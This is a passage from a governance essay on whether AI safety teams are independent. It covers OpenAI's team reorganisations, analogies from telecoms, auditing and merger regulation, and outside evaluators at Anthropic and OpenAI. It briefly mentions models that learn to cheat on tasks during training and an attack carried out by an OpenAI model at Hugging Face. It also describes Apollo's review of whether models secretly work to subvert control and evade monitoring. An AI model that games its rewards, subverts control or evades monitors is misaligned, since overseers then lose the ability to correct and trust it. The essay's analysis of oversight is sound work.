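These closures differ in importance. Superalignment was a research team of about 25 people that had been publicly promised resources, and Goldman (2024) relayed a Bloomberg report that OpenAI would fold it into its broader research. AGI Readiness advised on whether the company and the world were prepared for very capable AI. Mission Alignment may not belong in the list, because accounts of its purpose differ. Ropek (2026), in *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team*, described its purpose as keeping AI systems safe and trustworthy, but another version of the same report, quoted by Ftrain, says it was meant to communicate the company's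 mission to employees and the public.

The Preparedness team matters most here because OpenAI's release decisions depend on the kind of assessment it does. The Financial Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July, and that senior staff in existing teams had taken over its work, with separate people responsible for biological and cyber risks. The change was reportedly part of a "streamlining" process (Dent, 2026). OpenAI's spokesperson replied, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The company said its research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI that improves itself all reported to Saachi Jain, its head of safety.

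The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) noted that OpenAI didn't dispute that the work had been divided among senior staff. It also reported that Dylan Scandinaro, who had led Preparedness since February, had moved to studying self-improving AI. The two accounts agree on more than the headlines suggest, but they still differ on whether specialists who share a manager make up a team. Independence depends more on whether someone compares risks across subjects and can report to the SSC without going through research managers. According to OpenAI's statement, the specialists report to Jain. Jain reports to Mia Glaese, who has led both research and safety since July.

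A company can reorganise a safety team without harming anyone's career. Nobody appears to have lost a job when Preparedness changed, and Google kept its AI Responsibility team employed when it moved the team to global affairs. This makes reorganisation harder to challenge than dismissal, because an evaluator usually has no legal claim over a new manager and a narrower subject, whereas she may have one if she loses her job.

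Teams also shrink without any announcement. Fortune (2024) reported that only about 16 of some 30 OpenAI employees working on AGI safety remained by August of that year. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, said people had been giving up individually rather than in a coordinated protest.

### What counting departures can reveal

Economists had a similar problem with central banks. Many countries' laws protected the central bank governor, but governments ignored some of those laws. Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti (1992) therefore counted how often the governor changed. Between 1950 and 1989, Argentina replaced its governor about 0.93 times a year, so governors lasted about 13 months on average. Iceland's rate was 0.03. In developing countries, more frequent turnover was associated with higher inflation, while legal independence predicted inflation poorly.

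By the same count, three heads of Preparedness left the post in 33 months, or about 1.1 a year, a higher rate than at Argentina's central bank. Aleksander Madry moved to other work in July 2024, his successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, stepped down in 2025, and Scandinaro moved in July 2026.

But three departures are a tiny sample, and people change jobs often in AI. OpenAI's chief revenue officer announced her exit after eight months, and Business Insider counted twelve executives who had left the company in 2026 by mid-August. A fairer test would compare safety managers with other managers of the same rank. If both leave at the same rate, the company may just have high turnover. That would still be a problem, because a leader who stays for a few months has little time to learn which executives ignore warnings.

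The count also leaves out people's reasons for leaving. Several senior safety staff left OpenAI in the summer of 2026, including Sandhini Agarwal, Johannes Heidecke and Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026). Some may have left after losing an argument and others for better offers. Turnover can also be partly a result of the trouble it is supposed to explain. Dreher, de Haan and Sturm found in 2008 that high inflation makes a central bank governor more likely to be replaced. A company might likewise replace a head of safety because an incident had exposed poor work.

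Low turnover can be just as misleading. A governor who always does what the finance minister wants may keep the job for decades, and so may a head of safety who never objects. Turnover is most useful as a warning that a protection isn't working. If a head of safety kept the job for five years, outsiders would still need to know what that person had opposed.

### The case for merging safety with development

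OpenAI's leaders have given a reason for these reorganisations that is worth taking seriously. When Superalignment closed in 2024, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, wrote that the company needed "a very tight feedback loop" and harmony between safety and capabilities. Chen made a similar argument in July 2026, saying that safety work needed an earlier and more direct role in decisions about models and launches, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* (2026).

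A separate team that tests a finished model finds problems when they are most expensive to fix. By then the company has spent months and perhaps hundreds of millions of dollars on training, customers are waiting, and every manager has a reason to doubt the result. A researcher who works on the training run can notice in the second week that the model has started to cheat on its tasks, and can change the rewards that taught it to cheat, so nobody has to use a veto. Catching problems early matters more now that models can do damage before release, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face.

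Merging the teams also lets safety researchers see failed experiments, hear engineers' doubts informally and examine strange results without sending a request to another department. The Information reported in 2024 that several AI safety experts thought separating Superalignment from OpenAI's other researchers might have been a mistake, partly because it could create an "us-versus-them dynamic". Developers who regard safety as another team's job may leave dangers for that team to find, and may see its staff as opponents. It is harder to blame another team when the same people are responsible for a model's abilities and its faults.

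The Next Web, in its case for OpenAI's change, noted that a central team's warnings can also be filed and forgotten. Its members may have high formal status but little effect on what engineers do. The best researchers may avoid it because they want to work on the most advanced models. A merged structure can also stop dangerous work. In August 2026, after safety had moved under Glaese, OpenAI paused its work on Astra. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) gives the company's account of a training pause after the Hugging Face attack.

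This argument is strong on how to build a safer model but weaker on how to decide whether the model is safe enough, because the two tasks require different things from people. The researcher who changed the rewards in the second week wants to believe that the change worked. Her manager answers for both the model's progress and its safety, and can trade one for the other in a private conversation. By the time a directors' committee sees the model, there may be no sign of the disagreement and no record that anyone wanted to stop. Critics of the July reorganisation also argued that a safety team inside research has less power to delay a product than one that reports separately, and OpenAI has no complete answer to this.

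Shared responsibility can also leave nobody responsible for objecting. In a meeting of twelve people who all care about safety, each may assume that someone better informed would speak up about a serious danger. Columbia's safety representatives had good access to the discussion but didn't challenge it. They needed their own money, their own analysis and a clear duty to question the programme's conclusions. Putting them closer to the engineers would not have solved the problem.

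The August pause doesn't settle the argument either. OpenAI hasn't disclosed who decided on it, and the attack had already embarrassed the company and alarmed regulators, so executives had their own reasons to slow down. A merged team will face a harder test when a few researchers think a model looks dangerous, no outsider has noticed, and a rival is about to launch.

NASA's later arrangement suggests a way to keep most of the benefits of both embedded and independent safety work. An AI company could place most of its safety researchers in the teams that build models, where they can find and fix problems early. A smaller group would have the same access to the training run but no part in improving the model. Its only job would be to write the case against release, and the SSC or a similar committee would set its pay, chips and staffing. Twenty people might be enough, and the company couldn't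 merge the group into its research teams without asking the committee.

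## What telecoms, auditing and merger control show about conduct rules and separation

If a directors' committee controlled a safety group's pay and staffing, the group would be harder to dissolve, but its parent company would still own it. Regulators of telephone networks, audit firms and mergers have long dealt with units in that position. They often tried conduct rules first, then had to decide whether the rules were enough or the owner should give up the unit.

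### Openreach and the 2005 undertakings

Openreach runs most of the cables and ducts that connect British homes to the telephone and broadband network. It belongs to BT, which also sells broadband, so many of BT's rivals depend on a competitor for their connections. In 2005 the telecoms regulator, Ofcom, was considering a competition investigation that could have led to BT's breakup. BT offered legally binding undertakings instead, and Openreach began work as a separate division in January 2006.

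Under this arrangement, called functional separation, Openreach had its own managers and offices, and the undertakings tied the managers' bonuses to Openreach's own performance. A rule called equivalence of inputs required Openreach to supply rivals and BT's retail business with the same products, at the same prices, through the same ordering systems and in the same time. A five-member Equality of Access Board, with three members from outside BT, checked that it complied.

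Compliance with that rule was fairly easy to measure. If Openreach connected BT's customers in six days and Sky's in nine, the gap would appear in its order records. The undertakings did much less about investment. BT still decided how much Openreach could spend, and a rival with equal access to an old copper line could not make BT replace it with fibre.

In July 2015 Ofcom acknowledged that regulation could limit but not remove BT's incentive to discriminate against rivals, according to WiredGov's *Ofcom completes first phase of digital communications review*. ISPreview's *Ofcom Publishes 2025 UK Report on Openreach’s Independence* (2025) recounts that in February 2016 Ofcom concluded that Openreach still had an incentive to make decisions in BT's interests. Ofcom also found that BT hadn't consulted rivals enough about investment plans that affected them, and that Openreach had invested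 too little in its network.

Ofcom also fined BT £42 million in March 2017 because Openreach had underpaid compensation to rivals for the late delivery of high-speed business lines. Openreach could extend a deadline if the customer agreed, but it had too often assumed that customers had agreed when they had not. BT expected to pay about £300 million in compensation on top of the fine.

An AI company could leave the same gap around investment. It might guarantee that evaluators can run every test on an agreed list, using the same version of the model as the engineers, and publish figures to prove it. Executives would still decide whether to pay for new kinds of tests, and that decision matters more when models gain abilities that nobody expected when the list was written.

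### Legal separation since 2017

Sky, TalkTalk and Vodafone wanted Ofcom to split Openreach from BT entirely. Ofcom chose legal separation instead, and prepared to impose it when BT's first offer fell short. BT agreed in March 2017. Under the deal, described in Ofcom's *BT agrees to legal separation of Openreach*, Openreach became a company with a majority of directors independent of BT on its board. The board appoints the chief executive and develops its own strategy and annual plans. BT can veto the choice of chief executive, but only if it notifies Ofcom.

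BT kept the most important financial decision, which is setting the overall budget within which Openreach makes its plans. BT also announced that its accounts would continue to include the new company in full. Ofcom still considered the commitments sufficient and released BT from the 2005 undertakings in October 2018, after BT had transferred the staff.

Ofcom created a unit to monitor the new arrangement, and BT and Openreach each run a compliance office that reports breaches to the unit. Ofcom's *Monitoring of compliance with the new governance arrangements relating to Openreach* (2017), a page it still updates, summarises the results. In September 2025 the unit reported that the commitments were working well. It had received reports of a few breaches and opened no new formal investigations.

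BT (2025) reported three breaches of its own in the year to March 2025, all accidental leaks of Openreach's information that it classed as trivial. In one case, a security director emailed BT's top executives a summary of a physical security incident. It included a breakdown of how the incident had affected Openreach's other customers. The recipients included the heads of BT's consumer and business divisions, which compete with those customers. BT said that one of the two heads had deleted the email and that the other's office could find no trace of it.

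This detailed record is reassuring about everyday discipline, but it is weaker evidence about deliberate favouritism, because these are the breaches that people notice and admit to. An executive who wanted to influence Openreach could do it in conversation rather than in an email marked as confidential. Ofcom has also paid attention to what executives say. In 2023 it warned Philip Jansen, then BT's chief executive, not to repeat some of his recent remarks, after he predicted that Openreach's expansion would end badly for many rival networks (ISPreview, 2023).

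BT's review reports that Openreach approved 104 papers under its commercial process that year and sent only three to BT for a decision. By that measure Openreach has a lot of real authority, but Aghion and Tirole's warning about self-censorship applies here too, because managers who know their budget may never draft a paper that BT would refuse.

Openreach's independence from BT doesn't prevent it from harming rivals in its own interest. In September 2026 Ofcom blocked it from offering broadband providers a discount of £9.50 a month for each extra fibre customer, because efficient competing networks might have been unable to match the price. Ofcom used its market rules rather than the 2017 commitments, according to TelecomTV's *Ofcom sets precedent by blocking Openreach fibre discount* (2026). A safety organisation with its own board would also develop its own interests, such as keeping its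 largest client.

A month later TalkTalk, one of the companies that had campaigned for a full break-up, was insolvent, and BT had bought its broadband business from the administrators. TelecomTV's *BT takeover deal saves broadband player TalkTalk from collapse* put the two companies' combined share of the retail broadband market at more than 32%. Budaly (2026), in *Virgin Media Owners Ask CMA To Revisit UK Fiber Biz Deal*, reported that the government had allowed the deal. Ofcom relies partly on BT's rivals to report unfair treatment by Openreach, and the deal leaves one fewer rival to do so.

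The effect of legal separation is hard to isolate. Openreach's fibre network reached more than 18 million premises by 2025, a large change for a company that Ofcom had accused of investing too little. But new competitors were also building networks, and in 2021 Ofcom introduced rules meant to encourage investment. Both could have pushed BT to spend more even if Openreach had remained a division.

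### How British audit firms separated their auditors

The four largest accountancy firms, Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC, audit most of Britain's big companies and earn much of their income from consulting and tax advice. An auditor who challenges a company's accounts may annoy managers who might otherwise buy other services from the firm. After the builder Carillion, whose accounts KPMG had approved, collapsed in 2018, several official reviews asked whether the firms should have to choose between auditing and selling other services.

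In April 2019 the competition authority recommended that audit have its own chief executive, board, accounts and pay, and that auditors and consultants stop sharing profits, according to Professional Adviser's *Big four must split audit and consultancy work says CMA*. It did not recommend breaking up the firms. In July 2020 the audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), turned much of the authority's advice into principles for "operational separation" and gave the firms until 2024 to follow them.

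Each firm set up an audit board with a majority of independent members to oversee the audit practice. The total paid to audit partners may not persistently exceed the profits from auditing, which prevents consultants from subsidising them. Individual partners' pay must depend above all on the quality of their audits. The firms must also disclose payments between the audit practice and the rest of the business.

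Tax Research UK's *The Financial Reporting Council refuses to bite the bullet* (2020) objected that it made no sense to demand separation without breaking up the firms. The FRC's *Big Four audit firms conclude transition period of operational separation* (2024) announced that all four had met the deadline for separation and promised to publish a yearly assessment of their compliance. Its *Annual Review of Audit Quality 2025* (2025) welcomed the firms' work on separation but warned against complacency.

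The FRC can check audit quality as well as whether the boards exist, because its inspectors review the files of finished audits. CPIA's *Audit quality remains strong in 2026* (2026) reported that 79% of the 116 audits in the latest round needed no more than limited improvements, the same as a year earlier. The figure was 67% in 2020, when the FRC inspected 88 audits by the seven largest firms. The rise is consistent with separation having helped, but the samples differ, and the firms also faced larger fines and a new quality standard during those years.

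The threat behind the principles has since weakened. In 2022 the government planned to give a new regulator the power to run operational separation and a reserve power to force a full split. CPIA (2026) reported that ministers had dropped both plans, so the firms now follow the principles voluntarily. If the firms still follow them over the next several years, that will be a good sign for conduct rules, because the firms could relax the principles at less risk than before.

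Two of the audit rules would be awkward to copy at an AI company. The ban on cross-subsidy works because audit clients pay fees, whereas a safety team earns nothing and always depends on money from the products it judges. Tying pay to the quality of people's work requires a measure of quality that their managers don't control. FRC inspectors provide one by grading audits, but nobody outside an AI company routinely grades its evaluators' work.

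### EY's attempt to split itself

EY, one of the four firms, tried to go much further than its regulator asked. In September 2022 its global leaders announced a plan, known internally as Project Everest, to turn most of the consulting business into a separate, publicly traded company and keep the audit business as a partnership. About 13,000 partners were due to vote on it.

EY's motive was largely commercial. Conflict-of-interest rules stop a firm from selling many services to companies it audits, which kept EY's consultants away from some of the largest technology companies. Separating from the auditors would have let them compete for that work. The new consulting company would have borrowed money and sold shares, partly to compensate audit partners for the profits they would give up.

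The plan failed over how to divide EY's tax specialists. Auditors need them to check a large company's accounts, and the consulting business wanted many of the same people because tax advice is profitable. Leaders of the US firm, EY's largest, thought the audit side would keep too few specialists and withdrew their support in April 2023. EY abandoned the split after spending about $600 million on it.

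A lab that tried to move its safety function to a separate organisation would face a similar dispute over the few people who understand how its models work inside. They can help evaluators find hidden faults and help engineers build a better product, so the lab would have strong reasons to keep them. EY's plan failed even though both sides stood to make a lot of money from it, whereas an AI company would give up control of its releases and gain mainly public trust.

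### Why merger authorities prefer to sell a business

When a merger would damage competition, competition authorities choose between rules and separation. They can make the companies sell a business, which is called divestiture, or let them keep it if they promise to follow rules on their conduct. Those promises may include a firewall, as in the UnitedHealth case.

Authorities have usually preferred divestiture to conduct rules because a buyer wants to compete without being told to, while a merged company under conduct rules has to keep acting against its own interests. John Kwoka and Diana Moss made this objection in *Behavioral Merger Remedies* (2012), when US officials were becoming more willing to accept promises about conduct. They argued that such remedies force a competition authority to act like a utility regulator, but without the staff or the detailed knowledge of the company that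 such regulators have. The company can also look for ways round the rules that the authority didn't foresee.

One of their examples was the 2010 merger of Ticketmaster, the largest US ticket seller, and Live Nation, the largest concert promoter. The Justice Department required the companies to sell one ticketing business and license their software to a rival. The merged company also had to keep its ticketing clients' data from its concert promoters, and it promised not to punish venues for using other ticket sellers. In 2019 the department said the company had repeatedly broken its promise about venues. The department extended the settlement by more than five years, appointed an independent monitor and set a penalty of $1 million for each violation. In 2024 it sued to break up the company.

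The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which shares merger enforcement with the Justice Department, published more encouraging evidence in 2017. It studied 50 of its merger settlements from 2006 to 2012, mostly by interviewing the companies' competitors and customers, and judged that more than 80% had preserved or restored competition. All the settlements that required companies to sell a whole running business succeeded, compared with about 70% of those that required them to sell only selected assets, such as a product line without the factory.

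The study also covered four vertical mergers, in which a company combines with a supplier or customer instead of a direct competitor. These most resemble an AI company and its safety team, because the worry is that the owner will misuse a unit others rely on, and authorities often settle them with conduct rules. The FTC judged the rules successful in all four cases, which is evidence that firewalls can work. But four cases are very few, and the FTC had chosen to settle them because it expected the rules to work. Interviews would also miss any misuse of information that the competitors hadn't discovered.

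Defence mergers are the usual exception to regulators' preference for making companies sell businesses, because the government is often the main customer and can watch the companies itself. When Northrop Grumman bought the rocket-motor maker Orbital ATK in 2018, the FTC ordered it to supply motors to rival missile makers on equal terms and to put a firewall around those rivals' secrets. The Pentagon appointed a compliance officer. A year later Boeing withdrew from the competition to build a new nuclear missile, complaining that control of the motors gave Northrop an unfair advantage. The FTC opened an investigation, but in 2020 Northrop won the contract as the only bidder.

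Merger regulators have recently become slightly more willing to accept promises about conduct, though the shift is clearer in Britain than in the United States. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson wrote in May 2025 that the agency preferred divestiture and would treat behavioural remedies with great caution. But within weeks the FTC let the advertising group Omnicom buy a competitor on the condition that Omnicom didn't coordinate advertising boycotts over publishers' politics. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority revised its guidance in late 2025 to be more open to behavioural remedies, though it still considers divestiture more dependable in most cases.

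When Paramount bought Warner Bros. Discovery in 2026, British ministers accepted promises about independence. According to Mondaq's *Q4 2026* (2026), the companies made legally binding commitments that included keeping Britain's Channel 5 News editorially independent of CNN International and CBS News, which would have the same owner. A newsroom resembles a safety team more than a broadband network does, because an owner can influence a newsroom through budgets and appointments without giving an order. It is too early to know whether the companies will keep those commitments.

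### When conduct rules have held

Conduct rules seem to have worked best where an outsider could inspect the records, a breach was expensive, and someone harmed by it could complain. The table compares four of these cases with the usual situation at a US AI company.

| Case | Who can inspect the records | What a breach can cost | Who is likely to notice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Openreach since 2017 | Ofcom, with help from two internal compliance offices | Fines if it also breaks market rules, and renewed calls for a full split | Rival broadband providers |
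| British audit firms | The FRC, which reopens audit files | Fines for bad audits, but none specifically for breaking the separation principles | Investors, often only after a company fails |
| Live Nation, 2010 to 2019 | The Justice Department, without a permanent monitor | A court case | Venues, which might lose concerts if they complained |
| Northrop Grumman since 2018 | A compliance officer appointed by the Pentagon | Civil penalties | Rival missile makers and the Pentagon |
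| An AI company's safety team | Mostly the company, and outsiders it invites | Up to $1 million per violation if it breaks its published framework, under California's SB 53 | Usually nobody outside |

A regulator that can't see a company's records has to rely on what the company tells it. Ofcom can demand data and investigate the answers. In April 2026 it began examining whether two BT brands, EE and Plusnet, had given it incomplete or inaccurate customer service figures, according to Advanced Television's *Ofcom investigates BT over information request breaches* (2026). Alex Tofts of the comparison site Broadband Genie said the fine could reach 10% of BT's relevant turnover, but he expected a much smaller one. An AI company that gave its own directors a misleading summary would rarely face a similar investigation or fine.

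The threat of separation probably influenced these companies more than any fine did. BT offered its 2005 undertakings when it faced a possible break-up, and accepted legal separation when Ofcom was preparing to impose it. The audit firms accepted the FRC's principles while politicians were discussing a forced split. In the owner's calculation, the threat makes K so large that the owner loses less by keeping a burdensome promise than by breaking it. AI companies have made most of their promises to safety teams without facing a comparable threat.

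Complaints are useful because the people who make them do much of the monitoring for free. A broadband provider knows how long its customers wait for a connection and can compare those waits with other providers'. But people are unlikely to complain if they fear retaliation. A venue that reported Live Nation risked losing the concerts that kept it open, so a period without complaints might have meant either that the company was following the rules or that the venues were afraid.

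### Where the comparison with AI safety breaks down

If an AI company suppresses a finding that its model could help someone build a biological weapon, competitors might lose some sales to a product that should have launched later, but they wouldn't know that a safety team had objected. They may also prefer not to complain, because a regulator who investigated one company's suppressed findings would probably ask for theirs next. The public would be in danger, but would learn of the finding only if an employee revealed it or the harm happened.

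The evaluators are the closest equivalent to Openreach's customers, because they know when a manager has shortened a test or rewritten a conclusion. But the broadband providers that buy from Openreach are separate businesses with their own lawyers, while evaluators work for the company they would be accusing. Evaluators who are dismissed also usually can't appeal to a regulator, unlike grid managers in Europe.

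Regulators can enforce a few of the AI companies' promises. California can take OpenAI to court over its 2025 agreement, and SB 53 requires developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. The European Union can demand information from developers of the most capable models and fine them up to 3% of their worldwide turnover. These laws mainly concern a model's risks and what a company discloses about them. They barely address whether an executive may cut the safety team's budget or replace its head, and a company that writes its own framework can usually leave out protections against either.

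There is also much less to measure at an AI company. Openreach handles so many orders that a statistician could detect a small bias in favour of BT. A large AI company makes perhaps a dozen important release decisions a year, each about a different model, so a year of records might not reveal whether executives had pressured the evaluators. An inspector would have to examine each disputed decision closely, with enough technical knowledge to tell a reasonable disagreement from one that merely suited the company.

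Even the successful cases were slow. Ofcom relied on BT's 2005 undertakings for more than ten years before deciding they were not enough, and the Justice Department took nine years to tighten Live Nation's settlement. An AI company might release several generations of models before a regulator noticed that its firewall had failed. BT could repay the rivals it had short-changed, but money could not undo a release that had helped someone start an epidemic.

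## Safety assessors outside the company

Nobody outside an AI company normally sees a disputed safety finding before the model goes on sale. Outside assessors could change that, and they are the closest AI safety has to structural separation. The company doesn't own their employer and can't promote them, dismiss them or move them to its public policy department. If they hold no shares in the company, they also lose no money when a launch is blocked.

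But assessors can't test an unreleased model without the company's permission. The company also decides what they see, how long they have and often what they may publish. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), the nonprofit SecureBio, which tests what models can do in biology, disclosed that OpenAI had agreed to give it five business days with Astra before the public release. SecureBio narrowed its assessment and then received only four. Under AEF-1, a standard that several assessors have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20.

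METR and Redwood Research also had to ask for more when they investigated the Hugging Face attack. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reported that they planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six there over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data. Because of the volume of material, they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described as having "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers".

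The two organisations stood by their findings and praised the access that OpenAI eventually gave them. Although OpenAI didn't pay their salaries, they acknowledged that their worry about deterring companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents affected how they drafted, edited and redacted the report.

In the owner's calculation, an outside assessor mainly raises q, the chance that people find out about an overruled objection. If trust is worth $10 million a month and δ is 0.95, raising q from 50% to 90% increases the expected loss from overruling an objection from $95 million to $171 million. The owner would then lose more by overruling an objection that would cost $100 million to accept than by accepting it. An assessor who sees only what the company selects would raise q by much less.

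### Accenture's evaluators at Anthropic

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei promised in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that Anthropic would let outside evaluators work inside the company. Six days later it chose Accenture, whose AI business Faculty will lead the work. Faculty's staff will try to make models misbehave, assess whether the models pursue the goals their developers intended, and test safeguards. Anthropic said embedded evaluators would have access comparable to an employee's, so they could observe a model during training, follow decisions about its release and speak directly to staff. They could also check whether the company was keeping its safety commitments, which an assessor who only tests a finished model can't do.

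Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Anthropic said the money would build capacity for this kind of evaluation, while Accenture promised to spend its share on "AI safety", a much wider category. Accenture's minimum averages $200 million a year, about 0.3% of its annual revenue of roughly $70 billion. Anthropic will pay for Accenture's work directly for now, but The Straits Times reported that Anthropic thinks the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources.

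Accenture also makes money when organisations adopt Anthropic's products. In December 2025 the two companies announced a joint business group to help large organisations adopt the Claude models, and planned to train about 30,000 Accenture staff to use them. A consultant who has just sold Claude to a hospital would not want Faculty to find it unsafe. When NPR asked about this relationship, Anthropic didn't respond and Accenture pointed to the press releases, which don't address the conflict. Accenture's release describes no firewall between Faculty and its sales staff. It presents the firm's knowledge of how businesses use AI as an advantage for the evaluators, and that may well be true.

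A firewall between Faculty and the rest of Accenture would need to block information as well as pressure. Consultants who learned early that Anthropic's next model had failed a test could steer clients towards another supplier, or warn Anthropic's sales staff. Accenture could keep Faculty's findings on separate systems and log Faculty's contacts with consultants, as banks do. It would also have to address Marc Warner's dual role, since he runs Faculty and sits on Accenture's management committee.

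On the day of the Accenture announcement, more than 100 researchers published an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The forum is an association of twelve research organisations, and the signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. They set out five conditions:

- Assessors should be "meaningfully independent". At a minimum, AI companies shouldn't own or govern them, do other significant business with them, or pay them according to what they find.
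- Each company should bring in several organisations with different expertise and let them publish their disagreements.
- Assessors should be able to publish their findings and speak to the company's board without a filter. The company may redact a report only to protect a short list of interests, such as security and intellectual property, and only within a time limit.
- The company shouldn't be able to punish an unwelcome conclusion, whether through a lawsuit or by ending the assessor's funding.
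- Assessors should have the same access as the company's own senior risk staff, apart from customers' sensitive data.

Accenture appears to fail the first condition because of its other business with Anthropic. The signatories ruled out only payment that depends on the findings, not direct payment itself. But Anthropic can decline to renew the contract, so Accenture has little of the security that the fourth condition requires.

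Accenture has about 9,000 clients and could lose Anthropic's fees without much trouble, whereas a small nonprofit that lost them might have to lay people off. Accenture also plans to assess other AI developers, which should make it less dependent on any one of them. The letter's rule on other business would exclude most large consulting firms and leave the work to a field of a few dozen organisations worldwide, by one estimate NPR quoted. But Accenture's size doesn't reduce its interest in selling services built on Claude.

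Evaluators' right to publish is also unsettled. Amodei said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". But Reuters, citing two people familiar with the talks, reported that in early October Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over publication. The labs feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals. Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before decided for themselves what to publish. For new firms, it reserved the right to comment on reports and approve them. If Anthropic treats Faculty, which it pays, as a new firm, it could block Faculty's reports.

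### What OpenAI's four assessors may do

On the same day that Amodei made his pledge, Altman promised outside evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI. On 16 November, the company announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The blogger thezvi quoted the terms at length, and Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) compared the limits on each organisation.

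| Assessor | Task | Duration | Contact with staff | Publication |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Four months, with six researchers | Only people OpenAI has approved, though Apollo can suggest names | Two reports, after OpenAI has requested redactions |
| METR | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards | No length announced | None in the announced terms | Findings, after redaction |
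| Transluce | Check the quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks, with about eight more planned for early 2027 | Only approved researchers | Nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | Study models' inner workings during training to find and fix faults | No length announced | OpenAI's researchers are its main audience | Lessons and findings as the work goes on |

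Apollo's terms are the most detailed. Apollo will examine four claims: that training didn't reward models for subverting control, that tough tests don't bring out such behaviour, that models haven't tried it when OpenAI's staff used them, and that their recorded reasoning would reveal it if they did. OpenAI will supply training data, records of rewards and unfinished versions of models. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reported that the company may withhold information for technical, security or intellectual property reasons, but has agreed not to withhold it merely because it looks bad.

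The same rule applies to redactions. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but can't ask Apollo to remove a conclusion just because it is unfavourable. Apollo can tell readers how the missing evidence affects the conclusion. This protects Apollo's honesty fairly well, though readers may have to accept a serious finding without seeing all the evidence for it.

Another rule, on attestation, covers what employees tell the assessors. Suppose an engineer mentions over lunch that her team switched off a monitoring system for two weeks. Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, for instance from the system's logs. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. The rule keeps rumours out of the report and makes refusal somewhat embarrassing for OpenAI. But a reader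 who learns only that OpenAI declined to confirm a statement wouldn't know whether it concerned two weeks without monitoring or a trivial misunderstanding.

Apollo may never hear about the monitor. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo's assessors, its terms require them to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. Employees with something awkward to report are the most likely to want a private conversation. They will also remember that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers a month earlier in a dispute over sensitive information.

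METR can set its own priorities within the one training run OpenAI has given it. In October it had proposed a broad survey of the ways a company's models misbehave, with nearly the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the agreed scope was narrower. METR and OpenAI have agreed in principle on a second assessment, of the systems that monitor OpenAI's models, but haven't settled its scope.

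The limit on what Transluce can publish is serious because the Hugging Face attack happened during internal testing. If Transluce found that OpenAI's tests had missed a fault in a model reserved for OpenAI's own staff, the public wouldn't learn of it from Transluce. The planned second stage would be more useful to outsiders because OpenAI intends to show Transluce how test results influence its release decisions.

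Goodfire is closer to a contractor than an overseer. Its software will help OpenAI's researchers correct problems during training, which could make the models safer without the public learning much about them. The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down.

All three dismissed researchers thought these agreements fell short of Altman's pledge. Mikita Balesni recalled that in his last week at OpenAI, outside auditors were negotiating over small improvements to their access. He asked colleagues why they were having those conversations at all, given Altman's promise, and nobody had a good answer. Tomek Korbak called the pledge "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to quietly abandon. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, noted that none of the assessors could read the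 company's internal Slack messages, where they might discover problems they hadn't known to ask about. None of the four assessments covers whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules, though thezvi regards checking this as the main job of an embedded evaluator.

OpenAI replied that embedded assessment has no established standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work with outside assessors, said they would have deep access to the tools and models most important for judging the company's safety claims.

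A leaked training method could be worth billions of dollars to a rival, so a company has good reasons to start with short, narrow pilots. The critics are still right about the pledge, because an employee with access only to approved colleagues and no Slack account would struggle to do an ordinary job. But the narrow assessments could produce valuable evidence. In its review of internal use, for example, Apollo might find an attempt at subversion that OpenAI's staff had missed.

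### Who pays the assessors

The simplest way to fund an assessment is for the company to pay for it. In response to a survey, OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that it had paid some private consultants for safety evaluations, but that payment didn't depend on their findings. Paying a fixed fee whatever the findings removes the most obvious incentive to please the client, but the assessor still wants the next contract. In *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, Koivula and Tlaie (2025) compared such an assessor to Arthur Andersen, the auditor that overlooked signs of fraud at the energy company Enron before it collapsed in 2001. Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for its audit in 2000 and $27 million for other services. Koivula and Tlaie noted that studies of financial auditing have found that such incentives bias results in management's favour.

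METR relies on donations instead. In 2024 the Audacious Project, which pools money from wealthy donors, committed about $17 million to it. METR refuses money from AI companies and their staff, so no company can cut its income after a bad report. But it has disclosed that using their products for free and working with unreleased models encourage "a cordial relationship with AI companies". Another nonprofit, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), also refuses cash from leading AI companies and their executives. AVERI's director, Miles Brundage, said it took no compensation for an audit at Google DeepMind, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026).

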